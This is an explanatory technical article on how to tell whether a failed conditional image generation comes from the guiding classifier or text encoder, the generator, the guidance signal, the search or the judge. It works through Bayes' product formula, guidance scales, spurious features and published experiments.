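# What Failed Conditional Generation Reveals About the Guiding Model

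## Guiding models, generators and failed requests

Many systems that make pictures or text pair two neural networks, a generator that produces the output and a guiding model that specifies what the output should contain. The guiding model can be an image classifier, a text encoder or a model that scores drafts. The signal it sends to the generator is the request. Requests sometimes fail. For example, someone types "a red cube and a blue ball" and gets two red cubes. The guiding model may have no usable concept of what was asked for, the generator may be unable to draw it, or the signal between the two may be too weak. The picture can look the same in each case. Attribution means deciding which part is responsible.

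### The dumbbell images

*Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), a post on Google's research blog, made an early attribution of this kind. It described how to run an image classifier in reverse, by starting with random noise and altering it little by little to raise the classifier's score for one class, such as "banana". This did not work very well by itself, but it worked when the picture also had to share some statistics with natural images, such as correlation between neighbouring pixels. For the class "dumbbell", the pictures contained dumbbells with arms attached.

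Mordvintsev and colleagues attributed this to the classifier, which they said had "failed to completely distill the essence of a dumbbell". They guessed that the training photographs may never have shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it, but their post gives no count of those photographs, so the guess remained unconfirmed.

Their reading is fairly strong because no trained generator was involved. Besides the classifier, only a hand-made rule about pixel statistics influenced the picture, and that rule contains nothing about arms, so the arms must have come from the classifier. If a generator trained on photographs of gyms had drawn the picture, the arms could just as well have come from the generator.

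This inference has a limit. The procedure raises the score as far as it can, so anything that adds to the score tends to appear in the picture. Arms in the picture mean that arms raised the "dumbbell" score, but whether the classifier would miss a dumbbell lying alone on the floor can only be tested by showing it one. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) raises a more general doubt about pictures made this way. It shows that a "fooling circuit" built into a network can make the optimised pictures show almost anything while the network classifies photographs as accurately as before. There is no reason to think that anyone had tampered with Google's classifier, but such pictures evidently do not always reflect a classifier's everyday behaviour.

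### The networks involved

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. Most of the classifiers in this literature were trained on ImageNet, about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. One can also compute a classifier's gradient, which gives, for every pixel, the small change that would raise the score of a chosen class. The Google team used this gradient to change images so that the score rose.

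In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator turns a list of numbers, the latent code, into an image, while a discriminator learns to tell these images from real photographs. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator mistakes for real ones. After training, every latent code corresponds to some image.

To train a diffusion model, developers add a known amount of noise to a photograph, and the network learns to predict that noise. The model then makes a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing the predicted noise in many small steps. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, normally used 250 steps for their ImageNet pictures and got good results with as few as 25. Whatever its design, a generator learns from its training pictures which images are likely. The generator prior is the probability of each output before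 any request is made, and it is a rival explanation for anything odd in the result.

A text encoder turns a written prompt into numbers. It splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and maps each one to a vector, called an embedding, that reflects the token's meaning and the words around it. Developers usually train the encoder separately from the image generator and keep it frozen (Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues, 2026, *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*). Early systems used CLIP, later ones added the language model T5, and recent ones such as FLUX.2 use a general large language model.

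CLIP has several roles in this work. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained its image encoder and text encoder together on 400 million pictures with accompanying text from the internet. For each batch of N pairs, training pulls the embeddings of the N true pairs together and pushes those of the N² − N false pairings apart. The trained model measures how well any text fits any picture. Given the names of a thousand classes as text, it works as a classifier with no further training. Its text encoder can also be used alone in an image generator. When researchers use CLIP's score to check finished pictures, CLIP is the judge, meaning the person or separate model that decides whether the wanted thing is in the output.

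### Three ways of coupling them

In classifier guidance the request is a gradient. Dhariwal and Nichol paired a diffusion model with a classifier that they had trained on noisy images, since it has to score half-finished pictures. At each step the diffusion model proposes a slightly cleaner picture, drawn from a bell curve with mean μ and variance Σ. The classifier's gradient for the wanted class y shifts that mean:

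xₜ₋₁ ~ N(μ + w Σ ∇ log p(y | xₜ), Σ)

Here xₜ is the picture at step t, and w is the guidance scale, which sets how strongly the request is weighted relative to the generator prior.

Most text-to-image systems work differently. The text encoder E processes the prompt, and the generator takes the resulting embedding as an extra input when it predicts the noise ε:

noise estimate = ε(xₜ, E(prompt))

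The encoder never scores the picture. This setup also has a guidance scale, which comes from the method in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022). The diffusion model predicts the noise both with and without the condition, and the sampler multiplies the conditioned prediction by 1 + w and subtracts w times the unconditioned one. Ho and Salimans wanted to avoid using a classifier partly because steering by its gradient looks much like an adversarial attack, in which someone alters a picture until a classifier gives the wrong answer.

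When a generator is given an embedding, the result still depends heavily on the generator. Spingarn and colleagues averaged out everything in the embeddings except each word's meaning and position. Three image models (Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 Schnell and FLUX.2 Klein) still produced pictures about as good, and about as faithful to the prompt, as before. An encoder can therefore correctly represent which colour belongs to which object, known as binding, while the generator makes little use of that information, so a picture with colours on the wrong objects is poor evidence about the encoder.

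The third coupling is a search, and it needs no joint training. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, held both a GAN-style generator G and a classifier fixed. They looked for the latent code z whose picture gets the highest score s for the wanted class:

ẑ = arg max [ s(G(z)) − λ‖z‖ ]

The small penalty λ and a cap on each entry of the code keep z within the range of codes that real photographs produce. Codes outside that range are called off-manifold. The cap improved the pictures substantially. The search can return only pictures that G can generate. *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (Fang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) surveys the same procedure as a privacy attack called model inversion, in which an attacker might use a released face classifier to reconstruct the faces in its training data.

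### How requests fail

Failed images often leave out something the prompt requested. *Repairing Catastrophic-Neglect in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Attention-Guided Feature Enhancement* (2024) reports that, in a manual check of Stable Diffusion 2.1, 2.5% of images were wrong when the prompt named one object, 50.4% when it named two and 86.0% when it named three. In each case, more than 90% of the wrong images were missing a requested object. That model is now old, but the newer practice of using a large language model as the encoder has not eliminated such errors. *Large Language Models are Universal Reasoners for Visual Generation* (2026) still describes errors in counting, spatial relations and binding as prevalent.

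Sometimes an image model draws a related object instead of the requested one. When Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2024) asked for "a tea cup of iced coke" in *Lost in Translation*, they got the coke in a glass. They attribute this to iced coke and glasses appearing together in the training pictures. They collected 173 such pairs of concepts for which SDXL, a 2023 image model, gave no correct picture in 20 attempts. When they gave SDXL only the easily lost concept for the early denoising steps and the full prompt afterwards, over half of the pairs came out right, so SDXL was already able to draw those combinations.

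In a different group of failures, the object appears but only with something else, as the dumbbell does with an arm. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, call a feature core if it is always part of the object and spurious if it only tends to occur with the object, like fingers in pictures of the class "band aid". Their crowd workers inspected 1,160 features that a classifier used for 232 ImageNet classes and judged 160 of the features spurious. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, screened all 1,000 classes and found 322 spurious features in 233 of them. The supplement to the conference version, *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023), lists "dumbbell" among the classes with a reported spurious feature, though that feature is not necessarily the arm.

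Neuhaus and colleagues also checked real photographs, which the Google post had not done. For "hummingbird", the companion was a bird feeder. About 15% of the training photographs for that class showed a feeder, and another 15% showed part of one. They then collected real photographs of feeders with no hummingbird present, and four ImageNet classifiers labelled them "hummingbird".

Objects that often accompany a class also appear when a trained generator produces the images, but it is then harder to tell whether they come from the classifier. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) used classifiers to steer a diffusion model towards the class "white shark", and the resulting images included the cages that protect divers, which are common in that class's training photographs. In their search over latent codes, Nguyen and colleagues got a lawn mower standing on grass and argued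 that this gives more confidence that the classifier attends to the grass. They may be right, but like the classifier, their generator was trained on ImageNet, where lawn mowers presumably stand on grass. They recognized this problem and ran a separate experiment to test whether such images reflect the classifier or the generator's prior.

Finally, the output may be noise, or close to it, and still score highly with the guiding model. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) bred images by random mutation and selection, keeping whatever raised a classifier's score. Within 50 generations, a classifier of handwritten digits classified patterns that no person would read as digits with at least 99.99% confidence. These requests succeeded by the guiding model's measure. Some of the images bred for ImageNet classes did have recognizable features of the class,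 such as the red stitching on a white background in the "baseball" image. This kind of search needs to produce only the features that distinguish a class from the others, not the whole object.

A classifier may have learned features a person would recognise even if using it to guide generation produces only noise. Neuhaus and colleagues used an adversarially robust classifier, one trained so that tiny changes to a picture do not alter its answer, because an ordinary classifier would produce only meaningless noise in their procedure. Yet the ordinary classifiers shared the spurious features that the robust one had revealed.

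### Five suspects

A failed request can result from a fault in the guiding model, the generator, the request, the search or the judge. The feeder photographs are clear evidence of a fault in the guiding model, since the pictures were real and no generator was involved.

The generator was at fault in a comparison by Dhariwal and Nichol. Their diffusion model could draw a tench, a freshwater fish, without a human holding it. No such pictures appeared in the samples from BigGAN-deep, a GAN that takes the class label directly as an input. The person holding the fish looks like the same kind of error as the arm on the dumbbell, but BigGAN-deep had no separate classifier that could have caused it.

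The same paper includes an example of a weak request. With w = 1 and a diffusion model that had no class information of its own, the classifier assigned the wanted class a probability of around 50% on the finished pictures, but they did not look like that class to a human viewer. Raising w to 10, without changing either network, produced far more convincing dogs for the class "Pembroke Welsh corgi".

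Nguyen and colleagues evolved images to raise an ImageNet classifier's confidence in each class. When they mutated pixels one by one, median confidence across the classes was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations. When they instead evolved small networks that produce regular patterns, it reached 88.11% after 5,000. The classifier was the same, and pixels can depict any pattern those networks produce, so high-scoring images existed that the pixel search had failed to find.

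Zhao and colleagues compared correct pictures of iced coke in a tea cup with pictures of it in a glass. People could see the coke in both, but the tea cup pictures got markedly lower scores for the presence of "iced coke" on two automatic measures, one based on CLIP. An experimenter who relied on those scores would have counted correct pictures as failures.

The absence of a requested item from a picture does not by itself show that the guiding model was at fault rather than one of the other four possible causes. *Follow the Flow* (2025) examined text encoders separately from the diffusion models they served and found that the encoder had correctly represented most of the items missing from the pictures. In those cases, the failure more likely lay in the diffusion model.

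## Why one failure can fit two explanations

Guided sampling multiplies the probability that the generator would produce a picture without guidance by the guiding model's score for that picture. The results reflect only the product, so when a certain kind of picture is missing, either the probability or the score could be low.

### The product formula

Let p(x) be the generator prior for a picture x, and p(y | x) the probability that a classifier gives to the wanted class y. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each picture once the class is fixed:

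p(x | y) = p(x) p(y | x) / p(y)

The denominator is the same for every picture, so only the product above it affects which pictures are common and which are rare. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the gradient of log p(y) is zero:

∇ log p(x | y) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(y | x)

A diffusion model supplies the first gradient on the right, because its noise prediction, reversed and rescaled, points towards more likely pictures. The classifier supplies the second. Multiplying the classifier's gradient by w has the same effect as raising its probability to the power w, as Dhariwal and Nichol pointed out when they justified scales above 1. The guided sampler therefore aims at

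p_w(x) ∝ p(x) · p(y | x)^w

where ∝ means that the products still have to be divided by their total so that they add up to 1.

The shift of the mean at each denoising step comes from the same product. Dhariwal and Nichol multiplied the diffusion model's bell curve by the classifier's probability and treated the logarithm of that probability as a straight line with slope g near μ. Completing the square gives

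−½(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) + (x − μ)ᵀg = −½(x − μ − Σg)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ − Σg) + constant

which is another bell curve of the same width, with its centre moved by Σg. The straight line is a good approximation when each step is small, so the derivation works best with many steps.

According to the formula, an output is rare if either the generator prior or the classifier factor is small. Raising w increases the advantage of pictures with higher classifier scores. A picture scoring 0.9 has a threefold advantage over one scoring 0.3 at w = 1 and a ninefold advantage at w = 2. Raising w doesn't change the generator prior, so a picture with a prior of zero never appears, whatever its classifier score.

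The formula also covers classifier-free guidance, which has no separate classifier. Dieleman (2023) explains in *The geometry of diffusion guidance* that the conditional and unconditional predictions together imply a classifier, since Bayes' rule makes p(y | x) proportional to p(x | y) / p(x). The exponent in the product formula is then one more than the w of Ho and Salimans, so an exponent of 1 means conditional generation with no extra guidance. Both predictions come from the diffusion model. If the implied classifier gives a low score to some kind of picture, the text encoder may have left something out of the embedding, or the diffusion model may have failed to use it.

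### Two causes behind the same pictures

Suppose that someone requests "dumbbell" and nearly every dumbbell comes out with a hand holding it. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the generator have only three kinds of output, with these values:

| Output | Case A: prior | Case A: guiding score | Case B: prior | Case B: guiding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone dumbbell | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.009 |
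| Held dumbbell | 0.099 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.891 |
| Anything else | 0.900 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.005 |

In case A, the classifier recognises held and lone dumbbells equally well, but the generator almost never draws a lone one. In case B, the generator draws both equally often, but the classifier scores a dumbbell highly only if someone is holding it.

At w = 1 the products in case A are 0.0009, 0.0891 and 0.009, which add up to 0.099. In case B they are 0.00045, 0.04455 and 0.0045, which add up to 0.0495. Every product in case B is half of its counterpart in case A, so after division by the total both cases give 0.9% lone dumbbells, 90% held dumbbells and 9.1% other things. The generator is at fault in case A and the guiding model in case B, but even a million pictures would not show which system produced them.

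This ambiguity doesn't depend on the invented numbers above. For any mixture of outputs q(x) and any generator prior p(x) that gives some probability to everything in the mixture, a guiding model whose scores are proportional to q(x) / p(x) will produce exactly that mixture at guidance scale w = 1. We therefore can't infer anything about the guiding model from pictures made at a single guidance scale unless we know something else about the generator.

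### Telling the two cases apart

The most direct check is to show the classifier real photographs of dumbbells lying on the floor. It gives them 0.9 in case A and 0.009 in case B. This check doesn't use the generator. Neuhaus and colleagues likewise used no generator when they showed classifiers photographs of bird feeders without hummingbirds.

The test should also include noisy versions of the photographs, because an off-the-shelf classifier trained on clean pictures may not handle the noise present during guidance, as Dieleman notes. A classifier could pass the test on clean photographs and still give a lone dumbbell a low score under the heavy noise of early sampling, when the picture's layout is forming.

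Another check needs no photographs. Both networks stay as they are, and the experimenter varies the guidance scale and counts the lone and held dumbbells. Under the product formula, their ratio is

lone : held = (ratio of priors) × (ratio of guiding scores)^w

| Guidance scale | Case A: lone, held, other | Case A: lone to held | Case B: lone, held, other | Case B: lone to held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
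| w = 0 | 0.1%, 9.9%, 90% | 1:99 | 5%, 5%, 90% | 1:1 |
| w = 1 | 0.9%, 90%, 9.1% | 1:99 | 0.9%, 90%, 9.1% | 1:99 |
| w = 2 | 1.0%, 98.9%, 0.1% | 1:99 | 0.01%, 99.9%, 0.06% | 1:9801 |

In case A, the ratio of lone to held dumbbells is the same at every w, because the classifier gives both kinds the same score and raising equal scores to the power w leaves them equal. In case B, the two kinds are equally common at w = 0, because the generator produces them evenly, and each increase of 1 in w makes lone dumbbells 99 times rarer relative to held ones.

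The ratio is more informative than the share of lone dumbbells among all outputs. In case A that share rises tenfold between w = 0 and w = 2, but only because guidance removes the pictures without dumbbells, and it can never go above 1%. The rise could be mistaken for a sign that stronger guidance fixes the problem.

The ratio would also reveal faults in both networks. If it were about 1:10 at w = 0 and 1:99 at w = 1, the generator and the classifier would each make lone dumbbells about ten times rarer. The logarithm of the ratio is linear in w, so its value at w = 0 gives the generator's contribution and its slope gives the classifier's.

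Turning guidance down usually makes more sense than turning it up. A thousand pictures at w = 2 would contain about ten lone dumbbells in case A and most likely none in case B, a difference of only a handful of pictures. A thousand at w = 0 would contain about one lone dumbbell in case A and 50 in case B. But an unguided generator trained on a thousand classes may draw a dumbbell only once in a thousand pictures, so the experimenter may need a very large number. Someone also has to pick out the dumbbells, and the suspect classifier can't do this, because in case B it would miss most of the lone ones.

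### How real samplers depart from the formula

Practical guided sampling does not draw exactly from p(x) p(y | x)^w, because a diffusion model works on noisy pictures. For example, a noisy picture might be equally likely to turn into either of two clean ones, which the classifier scores 0.9 and 0.1. A well-trained classifier gives the noisy picture the average, 0.5. With w = 2, the sampler in effect squares this average, which gives 0.25. To match the formula, it would have to square the two scores first and then average them, which gives 0.41. With w = 1, nothing is squared, so the two calculations agree.

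Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, calculated the error exactly for a simple case in which each "picture" is a single number. Unguided outputs follow a bell curve with variance 2, and outputs in the requested class follow one with variance 1. At w = 3, the product formula gives a variance of 0.5. DDPM, a sampler that adds fresh noise at every step, gives 0.39, and DDIM, which adds none after the start, gives 0.25. At w = 10, the three values are 0.18, 0.11 and 0.002. The calculation assumes perfect networks, so better training would not remove the discrepancy.

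Another of their examples is more relevant to the dumbbells. It has two well-separated clusters of outputs, one per class, so a perfect classifier scores everything within a cluster almost equally. According to the product formula, guidance should then barely change the requested cluster. But both samplers moved its centre, and DDIM also made it lopsided. The ratio of lone to held dumbbells could therefore drift as w rises even in case A, where the classifier scores them equally.

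Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, observed a drift of this kind in a current image model, FLUX-Klein-9B. They chose prompts that gave a nearly even split between two versions of a picture at w = 1, such as a subject facing left or right, or a flower in one of two colours. They then generated pictures from the same 512 noise patterns at a range of guidance scales and used a vision-language model to sort the results. As the scale rose, one version made up a growing share of the pictures, although some variety remained even at high scales.

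This looks just like case B, but a prompt that does not mention direction gives the text encoder no reason to favour left over right. Pfrommer and colleagues instead explain it with a mathematical model in which guidance pulls samples towards the picture the sampler would make from an initial noise of zero. Starting from exactly zero often gave badly distorted images, so they tested the explanation by removing the coarse structure from the initial noise. The version that became more common was the one in the resulting picture.

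A shift in the ratio is therefore weaker evidence against the guiding model than the product formula suggests. An experimenter could make a picture from the same kind of flattened noise and see whether it contains a held dumbbell. If it does, the sampler alone might explain the shift. The experimenter could also track a feature that should not affect the guiding model's score, such as whether the dumbbell points left or right, and count only the shift in the ratio that exceeds the shift in that feature.

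Comparing w = 0 with w = 1 avoids much of the trouble. With accurate networks, sampling at w = 0 follows the generator prior. Sampling at w = 1 follows p(x) p(y | x) if the classifier's score for each noisy picture is also the average of its scores for the clean pictures that could have produced it. Real networks meet these conditions only roughly, as Dhariwal and Nichol's unconvincing corgis at w = 1 suggest.

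Which distribution a guided sampler draws from is still partly an open question. Bradley and Nakkiran proved that, in the limit of infinitely small steps, classifier-free guidance with DDPM at scale w amounts to alternating between two operations. The first is an ordinary denoising step for the requested class, without extra guidance. The second is a step of Langevin dynamics, a random walk that drifts towards more probable pictures, on a version of the product formula with the exponent 2w − 1. A long enough walk at each noise level would settle into that sharper distribution, but the sampler takes only one step per level. The proof does not cover DDIM, the more common choice, and gives no formula for the final distribution. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From A Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) also describes classifier-free guidance as popular but not solidly understood.

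### When a classifier recognises a concept but requests it badly

Scoring photographs does not depend on the sampler, but it tests only the classifier's output for a given picture. Guidance uses the gradient, which is how that output changes when the pixels change. A classifier can give nearly correct probabilities everywhere and still have gradients that point in useless directions, because even small errors can change sharply between nearly identical pictures.

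Developers usually train classifiers to minimise cross-entropy, which is the average of −log of the probability given to the correct label. The amount by which cross-entropy exceeds its lowest possible value is the conditional KL divergence. It is zero when the classifier's probabilities are exactly right. Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026), in *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, proved that a tiny KL divergence does not ensure accurate gradients. They started from the true probability and added a fine ripple along one coordinate x₁ of the picture:

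p̂(y | x) = p(y | x) · [1 + δ sin(n x₁)]

The ripple changes the probability by a fraction of at most δ, but it changes the gradient by up to about nδ. If δ = 1/n, the error in the probabilities approaches zero as n grows, while the error in the gradients does not shrink. If δ = 1/√n, the probability error still approaches zero, but the gradient error grows without limit.

In a simulation with 50 dimensions and δ = 1/n, the KL divergence fell from about 2 × 10⁻³ to 2 × 10⁻⁷ while the mean squared error of the gradient stayed near 0.343. With δ = 1/√n, the KL divergence fell tenfold while the gradient error rose from about 4 to about 300. No training procedure would produce exactly this ripple, so the example proves that such classifiers exist but not how common they are.

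Sahu and colleagues also proved a positive result. Low cross-entropy does guarantee accurate gradients under five conditions:

- The training data lie within a bounded region, as pixel values do.
- The classifier's probability for class y is twice continuously differentiable, and the gradient and total curvature of its logarithm stay below fixed limits at each noise level.
- On nearly all noisy pictures of class y, the gradient and curvature also stay below tighter limits, of order √d/σ and d/σ², where d is the number of pixel values and σ the amount of noise.
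- Class y has a probability P(y) above zero in the data.
- The KL divergence at each noise level is at most ε², with ε no larger than P(y)/√2.

The mean squared error of the gradient is then at most

C · ε / (σ² P(y)) · (d + logarithmic terms)

where C is a constant. The error shrinks in proportion to ε, whereas the KL divergence shrinks with ε², so halving the bound on the gradient error takes a fourfold reduction in KL divergence (ignoring the logarithms). Sahu and colleagues constructed a case in which the error really is of this order, so no proof can improve on the dependence on ε without further assumptions. The bound is weakest for rare classes and for nearly clean pictures, where σ is small.

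The theorem guarantees very little for an actual image classifier. With a thousand equally common classes, P(y) is 0.001, and the last condition requires a KL divergence below 5 × 10⁻⁷. Sahu and colleagues warn that the tighter limits on gradient and curvature may not hold for typical deep networks. The theorem is more useful for identifying smoothness as a property that matters alongside accuracy.

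One experiment used MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits, to compare two classifiers that differed only in their activation functions, the simple functions applied inside each layer. One classifier used smooth functions and the other used functions with kinks. They were almost equally good at recognising noisy digits, with accuracies of 0.867 and 0.861 and cross-entropies of 0.4013 and 0.4018. The smooth classifier had much smaller gradients and less curvature, and when it guided generation, a separate classifier recognised more of the resulting pictures as the requested digit. This is a small experiment on easy images, but it shows that two classifiers can recognise noisy digits about equally well and still differ in how well they guide generation.

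A high score on photographs of lone dumbbells therefore rules out case B, but it does not show that the generator caused the failure. The classifier may recognise lone dumbbells and still supply a gradient that does not lead to an image of one.

### What survives a search through a generator

When the guiding model works by searching a generator's latent codes, as in the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues and in model inversion, the generator also alters the request. The classifier's gradient ∇ₓs says how each pixel should change to raise the score s. The search can only change the code z, so it converts the gradient using J, a table of how each pixel responds to each entry of the code:

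∇_z s = Jᵀ ∇ₓs

A small step of size η in this direction changes the picture by roughly

η J Jᵀ ∇ₓs

Each column of J is a change the generator can make to the current picture, so the result is always a combination of these changes. A code with k entries can reach only a k-dimensional surface, or manifold, within the much larger space of all possible pictures. The search keeps the part of the gradient that is tangent to this surface and loses the part at right angles to it. It also rescales the tangent part unevenly, because multiplying by J Jᵀ gives more weight to directions in which the generator responds strongly to its code.

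Suppose a generator can vary a dumbbell's size, colour and angle but always draws an arm. The classifier's gradient might contain a large component that favours erasing the arm. If no small change to the code weakens the arm, multiplying by Jᵀ reduces that component to zero, so it has no effect on the search. The arm stays in the picture even though the classifier's gradient correctly favoured removing it.

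The filtering also has a benefit, because it keeps the search away from adversarial examples, the meaningless but high-scoring images that a search over raw pixels tends to find. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Model Inversion Attacks* that how much a generator helps depends on how well its training images match the private data.

Classifier guidance in a diffusion model has no such filter, because the sampler adds the gradient directly to the picture and relies on later denoising to clean up the result. Dieleman warns that a high guidance scale can therefore produce adversarial examples. Dhariwal and Nichol reported that they could raise the scale tenfold without getting any.

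Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, measured how much of a classifier's gradient is tangent to the set of images the generator can produce. Their alignment score is the length of the tangent part divided by the length of the whole gradient, so it runs from 0 to 1. A random direction scores about √(k/d), where k is the number of values in the generator's code and d is the number of pixel values in the picture. With k = 500 and d = 150,000, that is about 0.06. Face classifiers with ordinary training scored only slightly higher than random directions. Their scores stayed low throughout the search, even while the classifier's confidence in the target person rose steadily.

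Peng and colleagues conclude that the gradients of ordinary classifiers are mostly noise and carry little information about the class. The score alone cannot establish this, because it measures the gradient against one particular generator. A gradient that pushes towards something the generator cannot produce would also lower the score.

They tested their idea in two ways. First, they retrained a face classifier so that its gradients lay closer to the surface of natural images, as estimated from Stable Diffusion's image decoder. They then attacked the original and retrained versions with the same inversion method. Attack accuracy is the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier assigns to the right person.

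| Classifier | Alignment in training | Accuracy on test faces | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.175 | 96.53% | 77.92% |
| Model A | 0.253 | 94.92% | 79.68% |
| Model B | 0.339 | 93.75% | 80.76% |
| Model C | 0.406 | 91.80% | 69.72% |

Models A and B recognised fewer test faces than the original, yet they led to slightly better reconstructions. Attack accuracy dropped sharply for model C, which Peng and colleagues attribute to its poorer recognition. The gains for A and B are below three percentage points, and the retraining changed recognition as well as alignment, so the results are fairly modest support for their hypothesis.

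In the second test, Peng and colleagues changed neither network. At each step, their method, AlignMI, made 50 slightly altered copies of the current picture and averaged the classifier's gradients over them. Components that vary at random from copy to copy should largely cancel, while consistent ones remain. They tried this on three classifiers and two sets of faces. Adding random noise to the copies raised attack accuracy by 1.6 to 4.9 percentage points. Cropping, flipping and slightly rotating them raised it by 5.2 to 12.7 points, with the largest gain being from 71.4% to 84.1%. Peng and colleagues suggest that noise helped less because the classifiers had not seen noisy pictures in training and became less confident. Searches with AlignMI took about one and a half to three times as long.

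The improvement may not come entirely from better alignment, since a picture that scores well under many crops and rotations is also less likely to depend on a quirk of one classifier. This hardly affects attribution, because the classifier and the generator were the same before and after. The additional successes show that the classifier had enough information about those faces and that the generator could draw them, so some of the earlier failures came from the request.

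## Keeping the generator and changing the classifier

One way to deal with an unknown generator is to run the diffusion model twice from the same noise and with the same settings, changing only the classifier. Differences between the outputs must then come from the classifiers, provided that the sampler either adds no further noise, as with DDIM, or adds the same noise both times.

If the product formula holds, the generator prior cancels out of the comparison. Call the classifiers f and g, and count lone and held dumbbells under each:

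(lone : held under f) / (lone : held under g) = [ (f(lone) / f(held)) / (g(lone) / g(held)) ]^w

Suppose that f scores lone and held dumbbells equally, while g scores lone ones 99 times lower than held ones. At w = 1, the ratio of lone to held dumbbells is then 99 times higher under f than under g, however rarely the generator draws lone ones. If it never draws them, the two classifiers can't be compared this way. The comparison also can't reveal any fault that f and g share, such as the link between bird feeders and "hummingbird" that Neuhaus and colleagues found in four ImageNet classifiers.

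### Two classifiers on a number line

Xiaoming Zhao and Alexander Schwing ran this comparison in *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From A Classifier-Centric Perspective*, using single numbers drawn from two classes. Each class followed a narrow bell curve with variance 0.05, one centred at −1 and the other at +1. They trained one unconditional diffusion model on these numbers, and two classifiers to predict the class of a noisy number. One classifier was a nonlinear network, and the other was linear, so it could only compute a weighted sum of the number and the diffusion step. Each classifier then guided the same diffusion model from the same starting noise.

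Guidance bent the paths of the numbers away from zero, where the classifier's decision boundary lies. The form of the request explains why. If a classifier gives class +1 the probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−kx)), where k is the steepness of its response, then guidance towards that class pushes the number x with strength

d log p / dx = k(1 − p)

The push is close to k where the classifier is confident of the wrong class, k/2 at the boundary, and almost zero where it is confident of the right class. Raising w multiplies the push, so numbers end up further from the boundary. Zhao and Schwing argue that this is why high guidance scales give clearer pictures. Because strong guidance makes borderline examples rarer, their absence is weak evidence that the classifier would reject them.

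With the linear classifier at w = 1, a considerable share of the samples from both classes landed in the wrong cluster. The nonlinear classifier had steered the same generator, so the problem was the linear classifier or the guidance it provided.

It would be easy to conclude that the linear classifier had not learned which numbers belong to which class. But the data are symmetrical about zero, so a well-trained linear classifier should also put its boundary there, and it would then sort the numbers as accurately as any other. A short calculation suggests that the strength of its push was the problem. Write a noisy number as √a · x₀ + √(1 − a) · noise, where x₀ is the clean number and a runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise). For these two bell curves, the correct steepness is

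k = 2√a / (0.05a + 1 − a)

This is 0.7 at a = 0.1, 2.7 at a = 0.5 and 40 at a = 1. A linear classifier has the same k at every step, so its push can't strengthen as the number becomes less noisy.

Zhao and Schwing found the same pattern with points in a plane, using two classes shaped like branching trees that overlapped to varying degrees. They again chose linear classifiers. At w = 1, many points fell in the wrong class, which they attribute to a weak signal from the classifier. At a much higher scale (5 or 400), most points had the right class, though some lay far from any real data. So when a new classifier fixes a failure, the old one may have had the right boundary but guided the samples too weakly.

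### Does guidance reproduce the conditional model?

The comparison has another weakness. Classifier guidance relies on splitting each denoising step for class y into two factors:

p(xₜ | xₜ₊₁, y) ∝ p(xₜ | xₜ₊₁) · p(y | xₜ)

Zhao and Schwing tested this with pairs of clusters at ±1, ±0.5 and ±0.1. For each pair, they trained a conditional diffusion model for the left side of the formula, and an unconditional model plus a classifier for the right side. They drew 20,000 samples from each side with the same starting noise, compared them at every step, and found that the two sides did not match.

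They blame the assumption, in Dhariwal and Nichol's derivation, that the way noise is added to a picture doesn't depend on its class. This explanation is doubtful because developers design ordinary diffusion models to add noise without using the label, so the assumption is true by construction and the formula follows from Bayes' rule. Errors in the three trained networks and the straight-line approximation used at each step are likelier causes, but the experiment can't separate them.

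Whatever its cause, the mismatch limits what swapping classifiers can establish. Some of the error comes from how the classifier and generator are coupled, and that error may differ between the two classifiers. The straight-line approximation is less accurate for a classifier with steep, irregular gradients than for a smooth one. The swap therefore shows that the classifiers differ in some way, but testing whether their concepts differ requires showing both the same pictures.

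### Searching for pictures that divide two classifiers

In *DiG-IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein built that step into the method by searching a generator's outputs for a picture that one classifier confidently assigns to a class and another does not. Both classifiers score the same picture, so the generator cannot explain why their scores differ.

The generator is Stable Diffusion with its weights frozen. It runs with the DDIM sampler, so the finished picture depends entirely on three inputs:

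- the starting noise z_T
- the embedding of the prompt, C
- the embedding of an empty prompt, ∅, which classifier-free guidance needs for its unconditional prediction

Normally the two embeddings are the same at every step. DiG-IN gives each step t its own copies, Cₜ and ∅ₜ, and treats all of them as adjustable, along with the starting noise. The search begins with random noise and the prompt "a photograph of a" followed by the class name. After generating a picture x, it computes

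p_f(y | x) − p_g(y | x)

which is classifier f's confidence in class y minus classifier g's. It then traces the gradient of this difference back through the image decoder and every denoising step to the noise and the embeddings, adjusts them slightly, and generates again. The search for disagreements used 25 denoising steps and only 15 rounds of adjustment.

In the most informative comparison, f was a zero-shot CLIP classifier, which assigns a picture to whichever class name has the closest text embedding, and g was ConvNeXt-B, a classifier trained on ImageNet. The search found pictures that matched the words in a class name without showing the object. For "wooden spoon", it found a spoon on a wooden table. For "space bar", the keyboard key, it found the words "space bar" in front of a starry background.

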